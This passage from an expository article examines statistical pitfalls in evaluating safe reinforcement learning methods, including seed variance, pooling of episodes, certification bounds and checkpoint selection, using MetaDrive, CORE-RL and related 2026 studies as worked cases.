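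The sign test gives a smaller p-value than the paired tests mainly because of seed 789. Its 26-point rise counts as only one seed in the sign test, but has much more influence on tests that use the size of the changes. Pairing didn't reduce the noise, because the rates for the baseline and the CLIP version have a correlation of about −0.3 across seeds.

These p-values are not corrected for the number of settings tested. With four independent comparisons and no real effects, there is a 19% chance that at least one gives p below 0.05. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) calls corrections for multiple comparisons critical when comparing algorithms in pairs, and the same reasoning applies to comparing one pair in several environments. A Bonferroni correction for four settings lowers the threshold to 0.0125, and no test in the table meets it. The corrected t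 interval for the change on Hard runs from about −26 to 2.

The correction would be unnecessary if Tetteh and Fleming had named Hard in advance as the setting that mattered, but their earlier paper suggests they had no reason to do so.

### The gain that moved from Medium to Hard

In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reported results for the same method on the same three MetaDrive settings. The catastrophe rate fell from 41% to 26% on Medium, with an interval of −26 to −5 points for the change, but barely changed on Hard, from 33% to 31%. By September, the gain on Medium had disappeared and there was a gain on Hard instead.

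One reason is that the June interval came from resampling 100 episodes per method as if they were independent, when they came from only five trained policies. The five baseline policies had catastrophe rates of 15%, 25%, 45%, 60% and 60%. A t interval over runs goes from about −40 to 10 percentage points, so the result that looked clearest in June was compatible with no effect.

The June paper attributed the pattern to how early the camera showed danger. On Medium it showed danger several steps ahead, while on Hard vehicles came into view too late for a warning to help. The September study tested for early warning in a racing task and found no sign of it, as none of the CLIP scores rose during the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. The plausible explanation had made a noisy difference between settings look more convincing than it was.

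In September, Tetteh and Fleming also changed the testing procedure. They used 50 episodes per policy instead of 20, fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. Because they had also retrained policies and added seeds, the two sets of figures can't show which change mattered most. In both papers, the test scenarios came from the pool used in training. The attempted remedy in June was to enlarge the pool to 10,000 scenarios, but the simulator chooses a scenario by taking the remainder when the test number is divided by the pool size, so test number 10,000 leads back to scenario 0.

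The new seeds provide some support for the gain on Hard. Five of the ten were not in the June comparison, and on those five the rate fell from 30.0% to 15.6%. Every CLIP run among them had a lower rate than every baseline run. Complete separation in either direction occurs by chance in 2 of the 252 ways to divide the ten runs into two groups of five, giving a two-sided p-value of 0.008. This subset was picked after the results were known, so the p-value overstates the evidence, but the extra runs didn't weaken the case for a gain.

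### Training the same method twice

The most informative check was accidental. Tetteh and Fleming had trained another set of CLIP policies, with five seeds per setting, to test a recalibrated confidence weight. The recalibration never took effect in MetaDrive, so these runs had the same configuration as the main ones. The June paper treated what appear to be the same runs as a test of calibration, and explained why calibration should make little difference there. In September, Tetteh and Fleming used them to measure how much the results vary by chance alone.

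| Setting | Baseline | CLIP, main runs | CLIP, repeat | Change between the two CLIP sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | 25.2% | −7.5 |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | 21.2% | −6.8 |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | 27.6% | +8.2 |

With only the repeated training runs, the gain on Hard would have been 4 points instead of 12, and Medium would have shown a small gain instead of a small loss.

Four of the Hard seeds occur in both sets. On those seeds, the method's rate rose by 11.5 points, from 23.0% to 34.5%, while the baseline's rate was 30.5%. The method therefore looked 7.5 points safer than the baseline after one round of training and 4 points less safe after the other.

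One likely reason is that MetaDrive draws new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario seed, and the researchers left this randomness on during training. Runs with the same seed can therefore meet different traffic. Rounding on graphics processors can also make their results differ. In *Beyond Model Capacity*, Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026) studied a stock-trading agent trained with PPO. Test returns from five runs with one seed spanned 70% of the range seen across 100 seeds, which they attribute to the order of arithmetic on the processor. The problem is avoidable in some systems. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies, whereas returns varied by about 7% across different seeds.

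Lin and colleagues' study also shows that repeating training can reproduce much of an apparent improvement. In their tuning experiment, the best setting beat the original by 13.4 points with five seeds. Five new runs of the unchanged original then beat its earlier result by 8.2 points.

The 12.2-point gain may still be meaningful even though retraining can produce a change of 11.5 points. The 11.5-point change compares two sets of only four runs, and averages over small sets vary more. Across both CLIP sets on Hard, the standard deviation of the catastrophe rate between runs is about 13 points. With that spread, the difference between two sets of identically configured runs should have a standard error of about 10 points with four runs per set and about 6 with ten. Chance can therefore easily explain the 11.5-point change, while the 12.2-point gain, with ten runs per set, is about two standard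 errors from zero.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the direction of the effect on Hard is detectable, because the interval over ten runs per method excludes zero, but that its size is imprecise. The interval allows any reduction from 3 to 22 points. The repeat gives more reason to distrust the size, because its five runs had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points, compared with 9 for the ten main CLIP runs. The main runs may therefore have understated the method's variability.

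Combining the two CLIP sets gives 15 runs with an average rate of 22.1%. The gain over the baseline shrinks to 9.5 points, and the t interval for the change in rate runs from about −21 to 2 points. The interval includes zero, which suggests that even the direction of the effect is less certain than the main comparison implies. However, this calculation treats all 15 runs as independent, even though four seeds occur twice.

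However, Tetteh and Fleming also trained ten more runs on Hard with each of two alternative sets of CLIP descriptions, and the catastrophe rates were 22.2% and 20.4%. Including the repeat, the 35 CLIP runs average 21.7%, about ten points below the baseline. Luck in the CLIP runs alone is unlikely to explain that gap.

However, all these comparisons use the same ten baseline runs. If those runs were unlucky, every version of the new method would look good next to them. The baseline's mean of 31.6% has a 95% t interval of about 22% to 41%, and 21.7% is only just below it. Another ten runs of plain PPO-Lagrangian would be more informative about the gain than another ten runs with CLIP. On the current evidence, the best guess seems to be a real reduction of less than 12 points.

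### Fewer catastrophes, less driving

Even if the reduction is real, it could mislead, because some of the CLIP policies hardly drove.

On Hard, 143 of the CLIP policies' 500 episodes (28.6%) had no cost and a return below 20, meaning little reward from the task, compared with 26 of 500 (5.2%) for the baseline. Tetteh and Fleming say the CLIP policies' episodes of this kind were concentrated in two training seeds, though two policies could supply at most 100 of the 143. They accept that less active driving may explain part of the safety gain.

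Inactivity could account for a large share of the difference. None of these cost-free episodes was a catastrophe, so removing them leaves 97 catastrophes in 357 episodes (27%) for the CLIP policies and 158 in 474 (33%) for the baseline. The gap falls from 12 points to 6. This rough calculation isn't a fair estimate of the effect among cars that drive, because it selects episodes by their outcome and some of those removed may have been good short trips.

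The improvement in average reward from −653 to −468 doesn't show that the cars made more progress. A car that does nothing earns a reward near zero, which would raise either average. Across the 36 policies tested in MetaDrive, mean reward and mean cost had a correlation of −0.995, so reward provides almost no separate information about progress. The share of trips completed or the distance driven would be much more useful.

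The CLIP bonus might encourage waiting, because the agent can collect it at every step whether or not the car makes progress. Tetteh and Fleming didn't test this, and the comparison with the baseline can't separate the effects of the bonus and the confidence weight.

FormulaOne, the racing task used to test early warning, is a more extreme case. The track has seven stages, and none of the 1,000 test episodes completed even one. Across six methods, average cost correlated with distance travelled at 0.98. Plain PPO went furthest, averaging 5.7 distance units at a cost of 342, while the CLIP version travelled 2.3 units at a cost of 16. Two methods that moved a lot account for most of this correlation. The other four covered similar distances, but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

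In June, Tetteh and Fleming had described the CLIP version as the only one that earned substantial reward on this track while keeping cost within the limit. Its recorded training reward was 31.8, but that included the bonus from CLIP, so it didn't show how little the cars were doing. When they tested the policies without the bonus, the reward was 0.06.

FormulaOne also had two PPO-Lagrangian baselines, and the choice between them reverses the result. The catastrophe rate was 8.0% for the CLIP policies, 2.5% for a two-run baseline with matching optimisation settings, and 18.3% for a three-run baseline with different settings. An exact permutation test on mean cost against the three-run baseline gives p = 0.018, the smallest value possible with five runs against three. This is valid evidence of a difference between those two sets of policies, but the difference can't be attributed to CLIP alone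 because several other settings also differed. None of the cars was getting round the track.

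## CORE-RL: intervals over episodes for one fixed policy

The MetaDrive experiments tested whether a training method tends to produce safer policies, a question that takes more training runs to answer. Someone deploying one finished policy only needs to know whether that policy is safe, and can find out by evaluating it over more episodes.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) designed an acceptance test for a buyer who can send observations to a policy and receive actions, but can't see the network or how the vendor trained it. To try it out, they trained one policy per algorithm and task for 10 million steps, always with seed 0. They trained the Lagrangian algorithms with a cost limit of 25.

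They then added Gaussian noise to the observations and actions to imitate imprecise sensors and motors. Each kind of noise had three levels (0, 0.05 and 0.10, scaled to the range of each variable). They tested every policy for 10,000 episodes on each of the nine combinations. Like a policy's own action noise, this noise can change the expected cost, so each combination is a separate test.

An episode fails if the policy doesn't complete the task or the total cost exceeds 100. GS and colleagues certify a policy at a given noise setting if an upper confidence bound on its failure probability is at most 5%. They wanted 90% confidence that all nine bounds hold, so they used a Bonferroni correction, which allows each bound an error probability of 10%/9, or about 1.1%.

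### Results on SafetyAnt

SafetyAnt is a locomotion task in which a four-legged robot must stay within a speed limit. A task failure means the episode ended early. The table gives the share of failed episodes for six of the nine noise settings.

| Noise | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 80.9% | 0.8% |
| Actions 0.05 | 98.8% | 68.0% | 13.1% |
| Actions 0.10 | 97.1% | 76.8% | 36.0% |
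| Observations 0.05 | 85.7% | 62.6% | 92.0% |
| Observations 0.10 | 86.0% | 64.1% | 92.0% |
| Both 0.10 | 87.8% | 79.7% | 92.5% |

Only the TRPO-Lagrangian policy without noise passed, with an upper bound of 1.04%. Adding a small amount of action noise made it fail.

The combined failure measure matters here because, judged by cost alone, action noise would seem to have made the PPO-Lagrangian policy safe. Without noise, 80% of the policy's episodes had a cost above 100 and fewer than 2% ended early. With action noise of 0.10, almost none had a cost above 100, but 77% ended early. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's mean cost also fell from 29.7 to 2.6 with observation noise of 0.05, while its mean reward fell from 2,863 to −52.

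The certificate doesn't show that a policy meets the usual limit of 25 on expected cost. None of the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's 10,000 noise-free episodes had a cost above 100, so with a mean of 29.7 their standard deviation can't exceed about 46. The standard error is then at most 0.46, which puts the policy's expected cost well above 25. The bound also depends heavily on the threshold. When GS and colleagues repeated the calculation for small bounded disturbances instead of Gaussian noise, the average upper bound for this policy was 3% with a threshold of 100, 38% with 50 and 80% with 25.

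### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The exact binomial method described earlier for the share of bad runs also gives an upper bound on one policy's failure probability, with episodes in place of runs. If k of N independent episodes fail, the bound is the failure probability p at which the chance of k or fewer failures equals δ, the permitted error. At any higher failure probability, k or fewer failures would be even less likely.

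With no failures, the calculation is short. The probability of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N, and setting this equal to δ gives

p = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If 300 episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/N, where N is the number of episodes. The bound assumes that the episodes are independent and that test conditions match those in use.

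According to GS and colleagues, a single test at 90% confidence can certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 45 episodes if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. Correcting for nine tests raises the minimum from 45 to 88. A few hundred episodes would probably have been enough to certify the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyAnt without noise.

Policies near the threshold need many more episodes, and even with 10,000, chance can decide whether a policy is certified. On SafetyCar, which is the SafetyCarGoal1 task from OmniSafe's table, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 4.60% of noise-free episodes. Its upper bound was 5.10%, above the 5% threshold, so it wasn't certified. With action noise of 0.05, it failed in 4.44% of episodes and was certified with an upper bound of 4.93%. The noise probably didn't make the car safer, because the difference is 16 failures in 10,000 episodes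 and its standard error is about 29. A failed certification also doesn't establish that the failure rate is above 5%.

### The Hoeffding bound

For mean reward and mean cost, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independent episodes and a known range of possible totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean cost is no higher than the measured mean plus

(highest possible cost − lowest possible cost) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

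An episode of 1,000 steps with a cost of zero or one per step has a total cost between 0 and 1,000. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is 1,000 × √(2.996/20,000), or about 12. That is about half of a limit of 25, so a policy would need a measured mean below 13 to pass. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1.5 million episodes.

The margin is so wide because it has to hold for every distribution within the range, including one in which half the episodes have a cost of zero and half have a cost of 1,000. Real costs often vary much less. If their standard deviation is 30, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.5 from the same 10,000 episodes. An empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance as well as the range, gives about 1.7 and still makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

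After correcting for nine tests, GS and colleagues had a margin of 15. The upper bound for the TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyAnt was therefore 44.7, and a lower bound of the same kind would be 14.7. Even with 10,000 episodes, this method couldn't show whether the policy's expected cost was above or below 25, although the standard error leaves little doubt that it was above. The bounds on reward are even less useful. Their margin of 300 implies an assumed range of 20,000, which might suit SafetyAnt, but on the PointGoal task it gave a lower bound of −278 for a mean reward of 21.7.

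### What one policy reveals about its algorithm

GS and colleagues' results are very repeatable for the policies they tested. They ran a second noise-free test of each SafetyAnt policy as part of another experiment, and the PPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rate was 80.9% both times. But a second training run could have produced a very different policy.

CORE-RL's SafetyCar policy, which had a mean cost of 28.9 without noise, illustrates the difference. OmniSafe's results for TRPO-Lagrangian on the same task have a mean of 26.8 and a standard deviation of 5.64. If that standard deviation is between runs and the runs are normally distributed, nearly four in ten new runs would have a mean cost below 25.

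The SafetyAnt table therefore does not show that TRPO-Lagrangian is a safer algorithm than PPO-Lagrangian. It compares one policy from each algorithm, and a single run gives no estimate of the spread between runs. At 95% confidence, one certified policy out of one is compatible with an algorithm whose policies fail certification 95% of the time.

Computing time may not have been the main obstacle to training more policies. At up to 1,000 steps per episode, testing a policy at one noise setting took up to 10 million steps, as many as training it. Training steps take longer because they include network updates, but running only a few hundred test episodes per setting would have freed much of the computing time for new seeds.

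### Pooling episodes from several runs

If a study trains ten policies and tests each for 1,000 episodes, pooling the results as 10,000 independent episodes is the mistake described earlier. Its effect depends on how much the policies differ.

The effective sample size measures how much information is lost. It is the number of truly independent episodes, each from a newly trained policy, that would give the same precision. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between runs, B/(B + W). Dividing the variance of a single episode by the variance of the reported mean then gives

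effective sample size = nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If the runs don't differ, ρ is zero and the effective sample size is 10,000 episodes. If each policy either always succeeds or always fails, ρ is one and the effective sample size is ten. The table assumes an average failure rate of 20%, which gives a pooled standard error of 0.4 percentage points and a 95% interval of ±0.8 points.

| Standard deviation between runs' true failure rates | Effective sample size | Actual standard error | Coverage of the pooled 95% interval |
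|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 95% |
| 1 point | 6,156 | 0.5 points | 88% |
| 5 points | 602 | 1.6 points | 37% |
| 10 points | 158 | 3.2 points | 19% |
| 20 points | 40 | 6.3 points | 10% |

A spread of ten points is realistic, since the catastrophe rates of the CLIP runs on MetaDrive's Hard setting had a standard deviation of about 13. More episodes per run would make pooling worse, because the pooled interval would keep shrinking while the actual standard error hardly changed.

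### Ten thousand episodes that count as ten

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) used this design, with ten seeds and 1,000 episodes per seed. Its method, PS2-RL, replaces any dangerous action with the nearest one that still allows a backup controller to bring the vehicle to safety. In one task, the vehicle has to follow a winding path that leaves the lane, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre.

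CORE-RL reports the pooled share of safe episodes separately from a summary over seeds, the worst seed and the largest violation. The table shows some of its results for the lane task. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to the soft actor-critic algorithm, and MPS switches to a recovery controller when the planned action looks unsafe.

| Method | Safe episodes, pooled | Interquartile mean over seeds (95% interval) | Worst seed | Largest violation |
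|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 16.7% (0% to 66.7%) | 0% | 1.03 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 73.7% (32.5% to 99.6%) | 0% | 76.94 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 97.8% (97.5% to 98.2%) | 96.8% | 0.67 m |
| SAC with a high penalty | 100% | 100% (100% to 100%) | 100% | 0 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 100% (100% to 100%) | 100% | 0 m |

For SAC-Lagrangian, the pooled safety rate is 30%, but probably none of the ten policies has a rate near that. Three policies that were always safe and seven that never were would reproduce every safety rate in its row. The mean would be 30%, the mean without the two highest and two lowest runs would be 16.7% (one safe policy out of six), and a bootstrap over seeds would give the printed interval. The 10,000 episodes would then have an effective sample size of ten. Pooling them gives an interval of about 29% to 31% for the share of safe episodes, whereas the exact interval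 for the share of safe policies, based on three out of ten, is 7% to 65%.

The quadrotor task, in which a drone flies a loop beneath a ceiling, has a similar case. CPO's safety rate was 70.0%, and its figures are consistent with seven policies that were always safe and three that were never safe. SAC-Lagrangian's pooled rate was 58.6%, but the interval for its interquartile mean over seeds was 19% to 100%.

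For MPS, by contrast, the worst seed was safe in 96.8% of episodes, only a point below the average. Ten equally safe policies, each tested for 1,000 episodes, would differ by about that much by chance. Pooling would do little harm here, but readers need the results for each seed to know that.

The largest violation adds information about severity. CPO was safe in more than twice as many episodes as SAC-Lagrangian in the lane task, yet at least one of its vehicles ended up 77 metres outside the lane. Like the worst run, the largest violation can be compared only between methods that were tested equally.

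The last two rows of the table are identical but rest on different evidence. The only evidence for SAC with a high penalty is its ten safe policies, and the exact interval for ten out of ten still allows up to 31% of new runs to be unsafe. The bootstrap interval of 100% to 100% doesn't show this, because resampling ten identical values always gives the same result. For PS2-RL, Yun and colleagues also prove that the safety layer keeps the vehicle within its limits whatever the network has learned. The proof therefore covers new seeds, provided that the vehicle behaves like the model in the proof and starts from a state the backup controller can handle.

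### Intervals over test tasks

Test tasks are another source of variation that an interval may or may not cover. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to improve at an unfamiliar task over repeated episodes without changing their weights. They compared an existing method, Safe AD, with a new one, A-Lag, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely and adjusts this penalty after every episode. They trained each method with three seeds and tested it on 30 or 32 new tasks per environment.

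Kwon and colleagues compute their bootstrap intervals by resampling the test tasks while keeping the three seeds fixed. They say so and print the differences for each seed, so readers can also calculate a t interval over seeds. Negative numbers in the table mean that A-Lag had the lower cost.

| Environment | Difference in mean cost, by seed | Interval over test tasks | 95% t interval over seeds |
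|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | −0.57, +0.09, −0.73 | excludes zero | −1.5 to 0.7 |
| PointGoal | −0.12, −1.79, +0.87 | includes zero | −3.7 to 3.0 |
| CarGoal | −2.60, −3.79, −2.52 | excludes zero | −4.7 to −1.2 |
| HalfCheetah | +0.34, −0.40, −0.28 | includes zero | −1.1 to 0.9 |
| Ant | −0.65, −1.10, −2.68 | excludes zero | −4.1 to 1.2 |

In DarkRoom, a grid world with a hidden goal, the interval over test tasks excludes zero even though one of the three seeds shows the opposite difference. This is good evidence that these networks would differ on other tasks of the same kind, but much weaker evidence that A-Lag would have a lower cost after retraining. Only CarGoal supports the conclusion about retraining, and even there three seeds are few.

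The results on Ant show that the narrower interval can mislead. Kwon and colleagues also tested A-Lag with its penalty switched off, which gives it the same training objective as Safe AD. Its mean cost was 3.54, against 5.55 for Safe AD, and switching the penalty on raised it to 4.08, so A-Lag's apparent advantage on Ant doesn't come from the penalty. The most likely explanation is chance differences between training runs, which an interval that keeps the seeds fixed doesn't account for.

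### Checkpoint selection

Researchers often save checkpoints of a policy during training and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score and then report that same score, the score will be biased upward.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true mean cost of 30, with a standard deviation of 30 between episodes. A ten-episode test has a standard error of 9.5. If the test means are roughly normal, the lowest of the 20 will average about 12, so an unsafe policy will usually appear far below the limit of 25. As with the CURL results that Agarwal and colleagues re-examined, more runs wouldn't remove this bias.

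Yun and colleagues avoided this by using ten episodes to choose a checkpoint for each seed and then testing it on 1,000 more. Ten episodes are a weak basis for the choice, since a policy that is unsafe in 2.2% of episodes, like the average MPS policy, will complete all ten without a violation 80% of the time. But the longer test corrects the reported score. Kwon and colleagues evaluated the final checkpoint.

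Evaluating the selected checkpoint on fresh episodes removes the selection bias from its score, but the score still measures the combined effect of training and selection. If checkpoints really differ in safety, the selected policy may be safer than the one at the end of training. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of checkpoints and the same selection rule for every algorithm.

Stopping a test at a favourable moment has a similar effect. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes in stages while certification still looks feasible. This saves time, but a tester who applies the ordinary bound after each stage and stops at the first pass will certify too many policies. A policy with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, checked at 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes, passes about 20% of the time, twice the permitted 10%. Fixing the number of episodes in advance or using a bound designed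 for repeated checks avoids the problem.

A buyer's own test also protects against selection by the vendor. Even if the vendor trained a hundred policies and submitted the best, the Clopper–Pearson bound from fresh episodes is valid for that policy. A buyer who tests several policies and keeps whichever passes needs a further correction. With four candidates and nine noise settings, the buyer must divide the permitted error by 36 instead of 9, which raises the minimum number of failure-free episodes from 88 to 115.
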